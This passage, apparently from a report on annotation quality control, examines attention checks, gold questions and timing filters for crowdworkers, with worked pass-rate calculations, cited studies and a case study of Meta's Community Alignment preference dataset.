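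The correlations between the comprehension questions were even weaker, at 0.29 to 0.37. About 82% of people answered each question correctly, but only 65.6% got all three right.

### Whether people who fail give worse data

Oppenheimer and colleagues tested this with an established finding about prices. Students imagined being on a hot beach, where a friend offered to fetch them a cold soda from either a run-down grocery store or a fancy resort. Students who passed the hidden-instruction check would pay an average of $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store. Those who failed would pay an average of $2.43 at the resort and $3.05 at the store, a difference that was not statistically significant.

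The students who failed also spent less time on the study (153 seconds compared with 191) and answered a personality questionnaire less consistently. Their answers to positively and negatively worded statements had a correlation of −0.28, compared with −0.57 for those who passed. But the students who failed said they were just as motivated, so asking people about their effort would not have identified them.

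The pricing result is weak evidence that the students who failed were reading carelessly. A direct test did not find a significant difference between the two groups in the effect of the store (*p* = 0.125), partly because the answers of those who failed varied so widely. The difference in consistency was significant and is better evidence of careless reading.

In a second study, the check came first and students had to repeat it until they passed. Of the 144 students, 50 failed at first, and 35 of those passed on the second attempt. The students who had initially failed gave average prices of $3.23 for the resort and $2.13 for the store, similar to those who had passed first time ($2.96 and $2.02). This suggests that they could do the task properly but had not been reading. That is a good reason to use checks to prompt people to read, rather than to exclude those who fail.

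However, training does not always improve workers' answers. *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020) summarises experiments by Berinsky and his co-authors in which training made workers much more likely to pass checks but did not produce better data. People may learn to recognise checks without reading anything else more carefully.

Checks could also distort later answers. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, by Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, describes earlier findings that people pay more attention and reason more systematically after encountering hidden instructions. This would usually help with factual labels, but it might not suit a requester who wants people's first reactions to a joke. The evidence of harm is limited, and the review in *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* cites experiments by Kung and colleagues (2018)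 in which common checks did not make questionnaires less valid.

The 2014 experiment shows how much a requester might gain by removing people who fail attention checks. Participants read about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally in an article that emphasised either public safety or free speech. According to Nakamura and Imai, the public safety version reduced support for allowing the rally by 36 percentage points among all participants and by 41 points among those who passed the check just before the article. Requiring participants to pass all four checks removed more people, but the reduction was no larger, at 40 points.

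Nakamura and Imai then treated each check as an imperfect measure of attention and used the agreement among three checks to estimate the effect among truly attentive people. The estimate was 48 points (95% confidence interval 34 to 62). This interval overlaps with the one for all participants (27 to 45), so the improvement may be smaller than it appears. The method assumes that, among equally attentive people of the same age and gender, passing one check does not make passing another more likely. Poor English could violate this assumption by causing the same person to fail several checks.

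#### Evidence from labelling

There is much less evidence about labelling, and a case from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) shows why the survey results may not be enough. Annotators read German TikTok comments and decided whether each one referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. Some items among the comments told annotators which answer to give. The researchers excluded one annotator who got two of three right in the qualification test, below the required 80%. They also excluded an annotator who passed the checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the other annotators on the question about negative portrayal. This person may have misunderstood the question, judged the comments carelessly or sincerely disagreed, and the checks cannot show which.

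Attention checks also agree only loosely with other signs of careless answering. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) used models to find unusual patterns in survey answers and compared the results with attention checks. Agreement was better for strict checks that tell people which answer to give than for comprehension questions or people's own reports of their effort. For one of the more informative checks, the AUC was 0.67, which means that a randomly chosen person who failed the check would be scored as more careless than a randomly chosen person who passed 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The mismatch could be due to either the model or the check.

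### Why attentive people fail

Some people have a good reason for a "wrong" answer. Curran and Hauser (2019), in *I'm paid biweekly, just not by leprechauns*, asked people to think aloud while responding to absurd statements. The title refers to a statement from earlier research, "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns", which someone might agree with because they are paid every two weeks. Participants occasionally gave valid reasons for answers that a researcher would have counted as careless, and this happened much more often with some statements than others. People may also answer wrongly on purpose, as a joke or because the check annoys them, but there seems to be no good estimate of how many do.

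Other workers fail attention checks because of a momentary lapse. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Justin Sulik says that this can happen to people who are trying hard, and that it does not make their data poor overall. The same article describes research by Leib Litman and colleagues on Mechanical Turk workers with a history of low-quality answers. When shown pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, 96% of these workers used the Indian names. Video interviews confirmed that such workers were real people, many of whom struggled with English. Paying more attention would not have helped them much with a check that hides a long instruction.

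The experiment with tips on false news suggests how many attentive people a strict rule can exclude. Nakamura and Imai estimate that 83.6% of participants had taken in the tips, but only 65.6% answered all three questions correctly. If a rule required three correct answers, its false positive rate, the share of people who had taken in the tips but failed at least one question, would therefore be at least 21.5% ((83.6 − 65.6) / 83.6 = 0.215). It would be higher if some people got all three right without taking in the tips. The estimate treats taking in the tips as all or nothing, although some people probably understood only a few of them.

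Requesters can reduce these mistakes by using several checks and allowing one failure. Suppose that attentive people fail each of four checks 5% of the time, that careless people fail each one half the time, and that all failures are independent:

| Rule | Attentive people removed | Careless people removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone who fails at least one check | 19% | 94% |
| Remove anyone who fails at least two checks | 1.4% | 69% |

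The more lenient rule spares nearly all the attentive people but misses almost a third of the careless ones. Which rule is better depends on how common carelessness is and whether the requester can afford to replace good annotators. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) suggests that its own checks might have been too sensitive, and reports that requiring more than one failure would have classed only 26 of 564 participants (4.6%) as inattentive.

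Using checks of different difficulty helps researchers judge carelessness more precisely. Failing an easy check is stronger evidence of carelessness than failing a hard one, because few attentive people fail easy checks. The explanation-rating study removed anyone who missed its hidden instruction, which the researchers considered an easy check, but allowed one mistake in five questions about the content.

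The material a check covers also matters. *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers* (Cuskley and Sulik, 2024) discusses a Mechanical Turk study in which the researchers concluded that very few of the 529 respondents had given usable answers. A quiz about the consent form eliminated 136 people, while the attention checks eliminated 16. Many people skip consent forms, so failing a quiz about one is weak evidence of how carefully they would read the actual questions. Requesters could misjudge annotators in the same way by testing them on a part of the instructions that has no bearing on their work.

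### Why careless people pass

Workers who take many surveys learn to recognise attention checks. *SURVEYMAN* (Tosch and Berger, 2014) quotes a Mechanical Turk worker who took more time over surveys with fair pay, but rushed through badly paid ones while "making sure to pass their attention checks". This worker could therefore have passed every check in both kinds of survey, despite putting less effort into the badly paid ones.

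A low failure rate among experienced workers is therefore hard to interpret. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* cites a study in which only 2.6% of workers with approval ratings above 95% failed attention checks. These workers may have been more careful than most, or better at spotting checks. The same two explanations are possible for the TikTok project, where the six annotators the researchers kept passed between 83% and 100% of checks across all phases and 100% in the main phase.

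One response is to make checks harder to recognise. The Psychonomic Society's *Out-thinking sub-optimal survey responders* describes an open collection of more than 660 statements that almost everyone should accept or almost everyone should reject. Researchers can pick from these and reword them, so workers are less likely to have seen a particular statement before. In labelling, though, a statement about the annotator's life would stand out among several hundred pairs of chatbot answers, whatever its wording.

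Even a well-disguised check tests attention at only one moment in a long job. The TikTok researchers included about ten checks per 100 items in the qualification test, five in the pilot and three in the main phase. An annotator who stops reading on a random fifth of items, and fails any check that appears at those moments, will pass all three checks in 100 items 51% of the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With ten checks, the figure is 11% (0.8¹⁰ = 0.11), but the requester pays for more answers that add nothing to the dataset. Requesters also need to spread checks over the whole job, because an annotator who reads the first 50 items and then gives up will pass every check among those 50.

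According to the Association for Psychological Science, Westwood's survey agent showed that current language models pass nearly all standard attention checks. People who use chatbots may still fail. About a third of suspected chatbot users failed Xu and Malkin's comprehension question, perhaps because they clicked carelessly through the fixed-choice questions themselves.

### Who remains after exclusion

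If some groups fail attention checks more often than others, removing people who fail changes whose judgements the dataset contains. Suppose a requester hires 500 native English speakers and 500 people who learned English later, and asks whether a joke is offensive. It offends 20% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 40% overall. If 10% of the native speakers and 40% of the others fail a check that uses a long hidden instruction and are removed, 450 and 300 remain. The second group's share falls from 50% to 40%, and the measured rate of offence falls from 40% to 36%, even if everyone answered the question about the joke carefully.

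The evidence is mixed on whether some groups fail attention checks more often than others. Oppenheimer and colleagues found no reliable differences in failure rates by age or gender in either of their main studies. But all their participants came from one university, so they could hardly have detected differences between generations or levels of education. In a review, Krosnick found more satisficing among people with weaker cognitive skills, which gives some reason to expect unequal failure rates in a broader group. The students who failed Oppenheimer's checks also scored much lower on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking (an average of 15, compared with 25), although careless answers to the questionnaire could explain part of the gap.

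Requesters could give the remaining members of an underrepresented group more weight. In the joke example, counting each of the 300 people as 1.67 and each of the 450 as 1.11 would restore the overall rate to 40%. This works only if people who passed the check have similar opinions to people in the same group who failed it. If the check mostly removes people with the weakest English, and they understand the joke differently, reweighting will not recover their views.

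It may be better to keep people who fail checks than to remove them. Requesters can make them try again, as in the second soda study, or report results separately for people who passed different numbers of checks. Berinsky and his co-authors reported results separately and found a weaker effect among people who passed at most one check than among those who passed all four. Nakamura and Imai point out that the two groups may differ in ways other than attention, so the comparison does not show how people who passed at most one would have answered if they had read more carefully.

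### The Community Alignment dataset

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta project that combined attention tests with several other kinds of quality control. The researchers collected 233,319 comparisons of chatbot answers for a dataset called Community Alignment. They hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data labelling company, at rates of $28 to $90 an hour. In each conversation, annotators chose the best of four responses to a prompt, then wrote a follow-up prompt and chose again, for two to four turns. The researchers instructed them to rely only on their own preferences.

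Label quality was hard to check because almost any choice could be sincere. Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore wrote attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, if the prompt asked for an essay for a high-school science project, one response would be an essay and the others would be a recipe, a joke and text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Anyone who read the responses should choose the essay, whatever their values. The tests also looked like ordinary items, with no instruction to give them away.

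All annotators began with a training phase of ten multi-turn tasks, and 9.4% of the tasks in this phase were attention tests. The project removed anyone who failed two or more. It also assessed annotators in "queues" of 500 people from the same country who worked in the same language. A queue could move on to the main phase only if its members had passed at least 85% of their attention tests.

Annotators also had to explain their choices in writing. Auditors read explanations from a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations and rated their quality as high, medium or low. A queue could move on only once at least 85% of its explanations were rated medium or high. In the main phase, annotators explained 28% of their choices, and auditors continued to review the explanations. The project removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted them in or appeared to have used AI to write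 them.

The project removed more than 350 annotators for failing multiple quality or performance checks, roughly one for every ten of the 3,603 in the final dataset. This total combines all the checks, so it does not show how many people failed the attention tests or how many of those removed had been careful.

The attention tests were probably a fairly weak filter for individual annotators. If tests made up 9.4% of the ten training tasks, the average annotator would have had about one. Someone who chose among the four responses at random would fail each test 75% of the time, but if the tests appeared at random, they would have had only about a 15% chance of failing two during training. Someone who glanced at the first line of each response would almost certainly have passed, even though that isn't enough to compare four sensible answers.

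The threshold for a queue also allowed some careless work. If 400 people in a queue passed every test and the other 100 clicked at random, the expected pass rate would be exactly 85% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25). The threshold could detect widespread carelessness or unclear instructions in a queue, but the written explanations were probably better for finding individuals who were not making an effort.

Those explanations also limited who could take part, because annotators had to write them in English so that the company could audit every country's work. The company selected people with some English even for tasks in Hindi, Portuguese, French or Italian. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences may therefore not represent places or groups where people do not speak English.

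## Gold questions

An annotator can pass every attention check and still submit wrong labels. Requesters use gold questions, which are real task items whose correct labels they already know, to find out how often an annotator is right. In a job about household advice, a gold question might pair an answer that recommends washing a wool jumper at 30°C with one that recommends 90°C. A careless annotator may get it wrong, but so may a careful one who knows nothing about wool or has misunderstood the instructions.

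### How requesters use gold

The requester first collects items with known labels, often by having experts label a sample, according to Klie and colleagues. Software mixes these with the other items without marking them. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), in which crowdworkers checked logical rules that a program had derived from online databases, cites advice that gold questions should make up 10% to 20% of the items. The software scores each worker by the share of gold questions they get right, and the requester sets a minimum score.

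Workers who fall below the minimum may get a warning first. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) warned workers on Mechanical Turk whose accuracy was too low, told them to reread the instructions, and blocked them only if it stayed low. Requesters can also retrain people or send their work back for relabelling. The data-labelling company Appen is stricter. According to its *Quality Management*, it removes anyone whose accuracy falls below the minimum at any point, drops all their answers from the final dataset, and has other workers replace them. In the project with the logical rules, each set of items contained one gold question, and a worker who missed it lost the pay for the whole set. Under that rule, someone who gets 90% of gold questions right would lose the pay for one set in ten.

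A gentler option is to keep everyone's labels but give some less weight. If workers make mistakes independently, the best weight for a vote on a yes/no item is the log-odds of the worker's accuracy, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This is 2.2 for a worker who is right 90% of the time, 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, and zero for one who guesses at random, so one vote from the first outweighs two from workers like the second. Le and colleagues cite an experiment on classifying films in which weighting workers by their gold scores raised accuracy from 95% to 99.8%.

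Gold can also serve as an entry test. For *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) needed people to find factual errors in computer-written basketball reports. To qualify, candidates on Mechanical Turk had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a report. Of the 18 people who took the test, ten made no effort, four tried but failed, and four passed. Three of those who passed accepted the job. An entry test can't detect people who stop trying after they are accepted, so requesters often combine it with checks during the job, as Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* describes.

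### Gold as a teaching tool

Requesters who check work as it is done can keep the results to themselves or tell workers straight away what they got wrong. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested such feedback in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), with Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around every face in a photograph. The researchers scored each box from 0 to 100 by how closely it overlapped with the correct one, and gave a missed face 0.

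The average score was 73.7 without gold images. It rose to 75.5 when workers got one gold image for every four others and saw their mistakes and the correct boxes after each gold image. Giving feedback only at the start of the job worked equally well. The average reached 79.3 when the researchers also displayed a running accuracy score, paid bonuses for accurate work, retested workers who failed, and blocked those who kept failing. Some of that improvement may have come from blocking the worst workers rather than from teaching. Feedback still did better than a change in pay alone. When the researchers paid in proportion to the number of faces in the image, the average fell to 69.1.

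Feedback also reveals which items were gold, so the requester can't use them to test the same worker again. And if the label is a matter of opinion, workers learn from feedback to repeat the requester's opinion.

### A pass mark of eight out of ten

Suppose a requester mixes ten yes/no gold questions into a job and keeps everyone who gets at least eight right. If a worker answers each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

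P(pass) = 45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

The three terms are the chances of getting exactly eight, nine and ten right. Four kinds of worker would do as follows:

| Worker | Accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 50% | 5.5% |
| Works carefully on half the items and guesses the rest | 70% | 38% |
| Works carefully on every item | 90% | 93% |
| Copies a model that is right 90% of the time | 90% | 93% |

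A worker who guesses on half the items is right 90% of the time on one half and 50% on the other, for an overall accuracy of 70%. The test removes nearly all the pure guessers but lets through more than a third of these half-careful workers. If 100 of 1,000 workers are half-careful and the rest are careful, it removes about 62 half-careful workers and 63 careful ones. Raising the pass mark to nine would let through only 15% of the half-careful workers, but it would also fail 26% of the careful ones.

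A requester can't tell from a low score why someone did badly. An annotator who tries hard but is right only 70% of the time has the same 38% chance of passing as the one who guesses on half the items. A requester also can't tell from a high score whose judgement the answers reflect, because gold only measures whether they are correct. The copier passes as easily as the careful annotator, even if the requester is paying for human preferences. Copiers who use the same model also tend to pass or fail together if they get the same gold questions, so a requester could easily accept all of them.

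In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's suggestions strongly influenced annotators' labels. The researchers hid two questions with well-established answers among each annotator's 20 excerpts. Annotators failed 11.6% of these questions overall, and the failure rate did not differ significantly between those who saw a model's suggestions and those who worked alone. A requester who looked only at the gold scores would therefore have seen no sign of the model's influence.

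### What more gold buys

More gold questions make the test more reliable, but every answer to one costs about as much as a new label and adds nothing to the dataset. The table keeps the pass mark at 80% and assumes that each worker answers 200 items in total:

| Gold questions | Guesser passes | Half-careful worker passes | Careful worker or copier passes | Share of the work spent on gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
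| 10 | 5.5% | 38% | 93% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 24% | 96% | 10% |
| 50 | Under 0.01% | 8% | 99% | 25% |

With 50 gold questions, the requester in the earlier example would remove about 92 of the 100 half-careful workers and only about eight of the 900 careful ones. More gold questions would not help against copying, because the copier's chance of passing would also rise to 99%.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best number of gold questions for a different kind of task, in which people estimate quantities such as prices. Some people consistently guess too high or too low, and gold lets the requester measure that bias and correct for it. If each worker answers *L* items, *k* of them gold, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

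(1 + 1/*k*) / (*L* − *k*)

A requester needs enough gold questions to measure each worker's bias well, but each one takes the place of an item whose answer the requester wants to know. The best number is roughly the square root of *L*, the number of items a worker answers, or about ten for a worker who answers 100. Using one or 50 instead would make the error about 65% larger. Fewer are needed if the requester also compares workers' answers on the other items. The rule does not apply directly to yes/no labels or to removing careless workers, but it suggests that the share of gold questions can fall as workers do more items.

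These calculations assume that workers' effort stays the same however the requester tests them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, consider annotators who receive a bonus for passing and put in only as much effort as they need to earn it. Luck matters more on a short test, so these annotators have to aim well above the pass mark to be safe. On a longer test, they can safely aim closer to it. The requester can counter this by changing the mark and the bonus, but some uncertainty about who passes remains. If effort were fixed, this uncertainty would shrink exponentially as the number of gold questions *n* grew. When annotators adjust their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), so quadrupling the number of gold questions reduces it by only a little more than half. Few real annotators will calculate this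 precisely, but many will notice that scoring 95% earns them no more than scoring 81%.

### Whether gold scores predict other labels

Gold questions are useful only if people who do well on them also do well on the other items. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this with 90 annotators on Prolific, who judged which of two chatbot answers was safer. Each saw nine pairs, two of them gold, and earned a bonus for getting both gold pairs right. For half the annotators, the gold pairs looked like all the others. For the rest, the same two pairs were attention checks, with an instruction to choose a particular answer.

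| Type of check | Accuracy on other pairs: got both right | Accuracy on other pairs: missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed answers | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both checks separated better annotators from worse ones, and gold seemed to separate them more sharply. But with 45 annotators per group and seven other pairs each, the difference between 11 and 7 points could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose the other pairs because they had fairly clear answers, so the experiment does not show how well gold predicts judgements on close pairs. Even the annotators who missed a gold question were right about four times out of five, so a requester who threw out all their work would be discarding mostly correct labels.

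In the basketball project, the three workers who passed the entry test found much the same errors as the researchers did. The researchers had also restricted the job to highly rated workers with American degrees, and nobody who failed the test did the main task, so it is hard to say how much the test itself contributed.

A worker's accuracy can also change with the material and the length of time worked. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 200,000 image-labelling tasks on a professional platform. Whether someone disagreed with the majority depended mainly on how ambiguous the image was, who the worker was, and how long they had been working that shift. A gold score from clear images in the first hour may therefore poorly predict accuracy on ambiguous images in the sixth. Requesters can partly address this by spreading gold questions across the shift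 and including harder ones.

### Choosing the items

Many projects choose gold by running a pilot and keeping the items on which people agreed most. Schroeder and colleagues had 15 people label 19 excerpts from the New York conversations. Agreement was low to medium overall, but 13 or 14 of the 15 people gave the same answer on some combinations of excerpt and label. The researchers chose four of these as test questions. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) did something similar in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, where annotators chose the more persuasive of two texts. They allowed each annotator at most one mistake per batch on these items and some attention checks. They also required a minimum level of agreement between annotators. Under these two rules, they had 15.9% of the annotations redone.

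Pilots are an easy source of gold questions, which can be quite effective against random clicking. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011) describes a task in which workers made 50 quick comparisons at a time. The researchers had noticed many seemingly random answers, mostly from a few people. They made 20% of the comparisons gold questions, chosen from those on which earlier workers had overwhelmingly agreed, and report that this greatly reduced cheating. They also limited how much work each person could do in a day and required a good approval record, so the gold questions were probably not the only reason cheating fell.

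If gold questions have the same mix of correct answers as the dataset, a worker who always chooses the most common answer can get a high score. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, workers sorted product search results into four categories, and the correct label for 83% of the results was "Not Matching". Someone who chose that label every time would have been right 83% of the time, while the average accuracy of workers in the five experimental groups ranged from 69% to 79%.

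The researchers gave each group a different mix of gold questions. "Not Matching" was the correct answer to 47% of them in the most balanced set and 84% in another. The majority vote was right on 87.7% of results in the group with the balanced set and 85% in the other, but only 25 and 17 workers in these groups passed the training, so the difference may be due to chance. There is still reason to balance the gold, since someone who always clicks "Not Matching" would score 47% on the balanced set and 84% on the other.

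### When the gold is too easy

Items on which nearly everyone agrees tend to be easy, so scores on them overstate the quality of the rest of the work. Suppose an annotator is right on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, and 40% of the dataset is hard. Their overall accuracy is 81% (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6). If all the gold questions are easy, the requester will estimate that accuracy at 95%, and the annotator will get at least eight out of ten gold questions right 99% of the time.

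Easy gold questions are particularly misleading when workers copy preference labels from a language model, because people and models mostly agree on clear pairs, such as the one about washing wool at 90°C. They are more likely to differ on close pairs, where a copied label could change the result. But close pairs make poor gold questions because careful people also disagree about them.

One remedy is to have experts label typical items, including hard ones, and to set a pass mark that allows for mistakes. Thomson and Reiter tested people on a complete basketball report and required them to find only 70% of the errors. Finding the errors takes effort and knowledge of the sport, and everyone who passed and took the job played or watched basketball regularly. That was desirable for checking facts about basketball, but a similar test could narrow the range of opinions in a task about preferences.

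### When the gold is wrong

Requesters sometimes take gold questions from existing datasets, which can contain many errors. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 5.8% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images, and up to 30% in GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions expressed in online comments. Even a few errors can make a test unfair. If one of the ten gold labels in the earlier example is wrong, the careful worker's chance of passing falls from 93% to 79%, and if two are wrong, it falls to about 50%. If the requester also gives feedback based on the wrong labels, workers learn to repeat the mistakes.

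Workers' answers can help find such errors. For *SemStyle* (2018), a project on writing image captions in different styles, the researchers labelled some clear examples themselves and required workers to get 70% of them right. They revised or removed a few gold questions that workers consistently missed. Workers could also challenge a gold label. Appen automatically pauses a job if too many people miss and contest its gold questions, so that the requester can review them.

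A gold question that many people miss may still have the right label. Removing it would make the gold set easier and could hide a real problem with the dataset. In such cases, Appen recommends clarifying the instructions, rewording the question or giving better examples.

### When workers recognise the gold

Workers may recognise gold questions if requesters reuse a small set of them, a problem on which Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research. Those workers' gold scores then overstate the quality of the rest of their work. The platform that the *SemStyle* researchers used avoided this by never showing a worker the same gold question twice. Workers who ran out of new gold questions could do no more tasks, so the researchers created more from items on which all three annotators had agreed. Under this rule, a worker who answers 1,000 items, 10% of them gold, needs 100 different gold questions,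 which is a lot for experts to prepare.

Software can produce gold questions more cheaply. In the project with the logical rules, a reasoning program found rules that followed from facts already in the database, which became gold questions with the answer "yes". The researchers also prepared some with the answer "no", so that nobody could pass by always giving the same answer. Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes a system that selects gold from workers' own answers, taking their accuracy into account, and regularly retires older items.

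For preference labels, Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to find pairs where its predictions of which answer people would prefer were almost certain. They tested this on six datasets. In most of them, the predictions matched the existing labels on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They suggest having experts check the selected pairs, which is sensible because some of the labels may still be wrong. Another drawback, for a requester worried about chatbot use, is that gold questions that are easy for one model are probably easy for others, so people who copy a chatbot should do especially well on them.

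Requesters can also generate items that should be worse than others, which lets them check workers without knowing the correct rating for any item. In *QAScore* (2022), workers on Mechanical Turk rated questions that computer programs had written about a passage. Each set of 20 contained 11 ordinary questions and nine controls, which included repeats and deliberately bad questions. A worker who rates the bad questions as highly as the ordinary ones is probably not reading them. Workers who passed the checks usually spent longer on each set than those who failed, which fits this interpretation. The drawback is that 45% of the ratings were used for quality control.

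### When there is no correct answer

Some tasks ask for opinions, and marking an opinion as wrong penalises people who hold minority views. Suppose a requester asks whether jokes are offensive, uses the majority's answers to ten of them as gold, and keeps only the annotators who match at least eight. People in a larger group agree with the majority 80% of the time, and people in a smaller group 60% of the time. If everyone answers honestly, 68% of the larger group will pass, compared with 17% of the smaller group. If the smaller group was 20% of the annotators before the test, it will be only about 6% afterwards.

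Using only jokes that almost everyone agrees on would remove fewer honest people. It would test whether annotators read the jokes, but the requester would learn little about how carefully they judge the divisive ones.

Accepting a range of answers also helps. For tasks in which annotators mark parts of a text, Appen's guide to text annotation test questions describes gold questions with several correct answers. On NVIDIA's six-point scale, a requester might accept any of the three ratings that favour the safer washing advice, since careful people could disagree about how much better it is. However, this makes it easier to pass by guessing. Someone who clicks at random has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting at least eight of ten questions right if only one rating counts as correct, but about a 1 in 18 chance if three do.

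*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes gold questions that do not favour any opinion. Workers compared pairs of rules and said which was more plausible. In the gold questions, the two rules differed only in the order of their conditions, so the expected answer was no preference. Workers had to get at least 70% of these questions right to start the main task. Someone who always answers "no preference" would get all of them right, so the requester also needs some pairs with a clear difference. The method would not work with NVIDIA's form, which has no middle option.

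## Timing filters

A timing filter flags or removes work done faster than a set threshold, on the grounds that nobody can judge two long answers without taking the time to read them. Unlike gold questions, timing data costs almost nothing, because labelling software can log when each answer arrives.

### What the software records

Requesters can time a whole task, a single page, or the gap between one submission and the next. *Web Survey Paradata on Response Time Outliers* (Matjašič, Vehovar and Lozar Manfreda, 2018) reviews survey studies that timed single items, questions or pages.

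A filter based on average time can miss careless work that page times would reveal. Suppose an annotator judges 20 pairs of answers, each of which takes a careful person about 200 seconds. The annotator reads the first ten pairs properly, then clicks through the other ten at 10 seconds each. The average is 105 seconds, so a rule that flags averages below 100 seconds would miss this annotator. Page times would show all ten rushed judgments.

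Respondents do change pace within a survey. Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Exploring the Effects of Removing ‘Too Fast’ Responses and Respondents*, analysed nine online surveys and found that individuals' behaviour varied considerably from page to page. They therefore looked both for respondents who were fast overall and for individual pages that were answered fast.

Gaps between submissions include interruptions. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) excluded gaps of less than a minute as skipped texts and gaps of more than 20 minutes as breaks.

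### Four ways to set a threshold

The simplest timing filter is a fixed minimum time per item. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), anyone who labelled an image in less than a second temporarily lost access to the task. In *XPASS-Vis* (2026), Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues set their minimums by doing the task themselves. Their annotators gave each picture or video clip ten ratings, and the minimums were 10 seconds for a picture and 30 seconds for a one-minute clip. These limits were lenient, since 10 seconds allows one second per rating. The researchers deleted 3,254 answers below the limits, about 3% of the total. They also flagged any annotator who was too fast on more than 20% of the items in any category.

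A reading-speed floor depends on the length of the text. Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, multiplied the number of words in each question by 300 milliseconds and counted any faster response as speeding. Other survey experiments have used 350 milliseconds per word.

Relative rules compare workers with one another. A requester might flag anyone who takes less than half the median time. *SLVMEval* (2026), a project on judging long videos, flagged workers who were consistently among the fastest 10%. A relative rule needs no assumption about reading speed, but it depends on most people working properly. If 60 of 100 annotators click through in about 30 seconds, the median is also about 30 seconds, and a limit of half the median will catch none of them. The 10% rule can also flag careful workers, because somebody is always in the fastest 10%.

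The fourth method is to split the times statistically into a fast group and a normal group. The requester fits a curve to each group and calculates the probability that an answer given in time *t* belongs to the fast one:

P(fast | *t*) = *w* *f*(*t*) / (*w* *f*(*t*) + (1 − *w*) *g*(*t*))

Here *w* is the share of answers in the fast group, and the curves *f* and *g* give the relative likelihood of each time in the fast and normal groups. Suppose 10% of answers cluster around 30 seconds and the rest around 200 seconds, and both clusters are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.5. Any answer under about 58 seconds then probably belongs to the fast group. This cut-off catches 91% of the fast group and 0.7% of the normal group. However, fast answers are not necessarily careless, as they could be answers to easy items or from quick readers.

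### One pair of answers under each rule

Take a question about tax law with two answers, 650 words in all. At 240 words a minute, it takes about 2 minutes 40 seconds to read. If the median annotator spends 200 seconds on the pair, the four rules would treat five annotators as follows:

| What the annotator does | Time | Fixed minimum (10 s) | Statistical split (58 s) | Half the median (100 s) | Reading floor (195 s) |
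|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the longer answer at a glance | 8 s | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Skims both answers | 45 s | Passes | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Reads everything at 350 words a minute, decides in 15 s | 126 s | Passes | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
| Reads everything at 240 words a minute, decides in 20 s | 183 s | Passes | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
| Picks the longer answer at a glance, then looks at a phone | 300 s | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

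The reading floor flags both careful annotators because 300 milliseconds per word is 200 words a minute, which is slower than many people read. This matters little for a 20-word survey question, where the floor is 6 seconds and reading takes about 5, so anyone who spends more than a second thinking and clicking will pass. For 650 words, the floor is 195 seconds, and the average reader has to spend another 32 seconds on the decision to pass. Zhang and Conrad note that college students typically read at about 200 milliseconds per word. A floor based on that figure would be 130 seconds, which would pass the average reader but still flag the faster one.

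Annotators may also have good reason not to read every word. If the first line of one answer gives the wrong tax rate, an expert may be able to reject that answer without reading the rest.

### Speeding and straightlining in surveys

Zhang and Conrad tested their floor on 5,523 members of a Dutch survey panel. On average, people answered 15.4 of 54 questions faster than the floor. Many of these answers were probably sincere, but the researchers wanted to find people who were often very fast, not to judge single answers. These people were fairly easy to identify. Of the quarter who sped most in the first half of the questionnaire, 65% were also in the top quarter in the second half.

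The researchers classed people who were in the top quarter both times as persistent speeders. These people straightlined on an average of 1.9 of eight grids of opinion statements, compared with 1.0 for everyone else. The link between speeding and straightlining was strongest among people with the least education.

Part of this link may arise simply because clicking down a single column is quick. On a grid of eight statements about immigrants, 32.4% of people who sped on that grid straightlined, compared with 0.9% of those who didn't. The comparison based on the whole questionnaire is less open to this objection, but it is still only a correlation, and even persistent speeders gave varied answers on about six of the eight grids.

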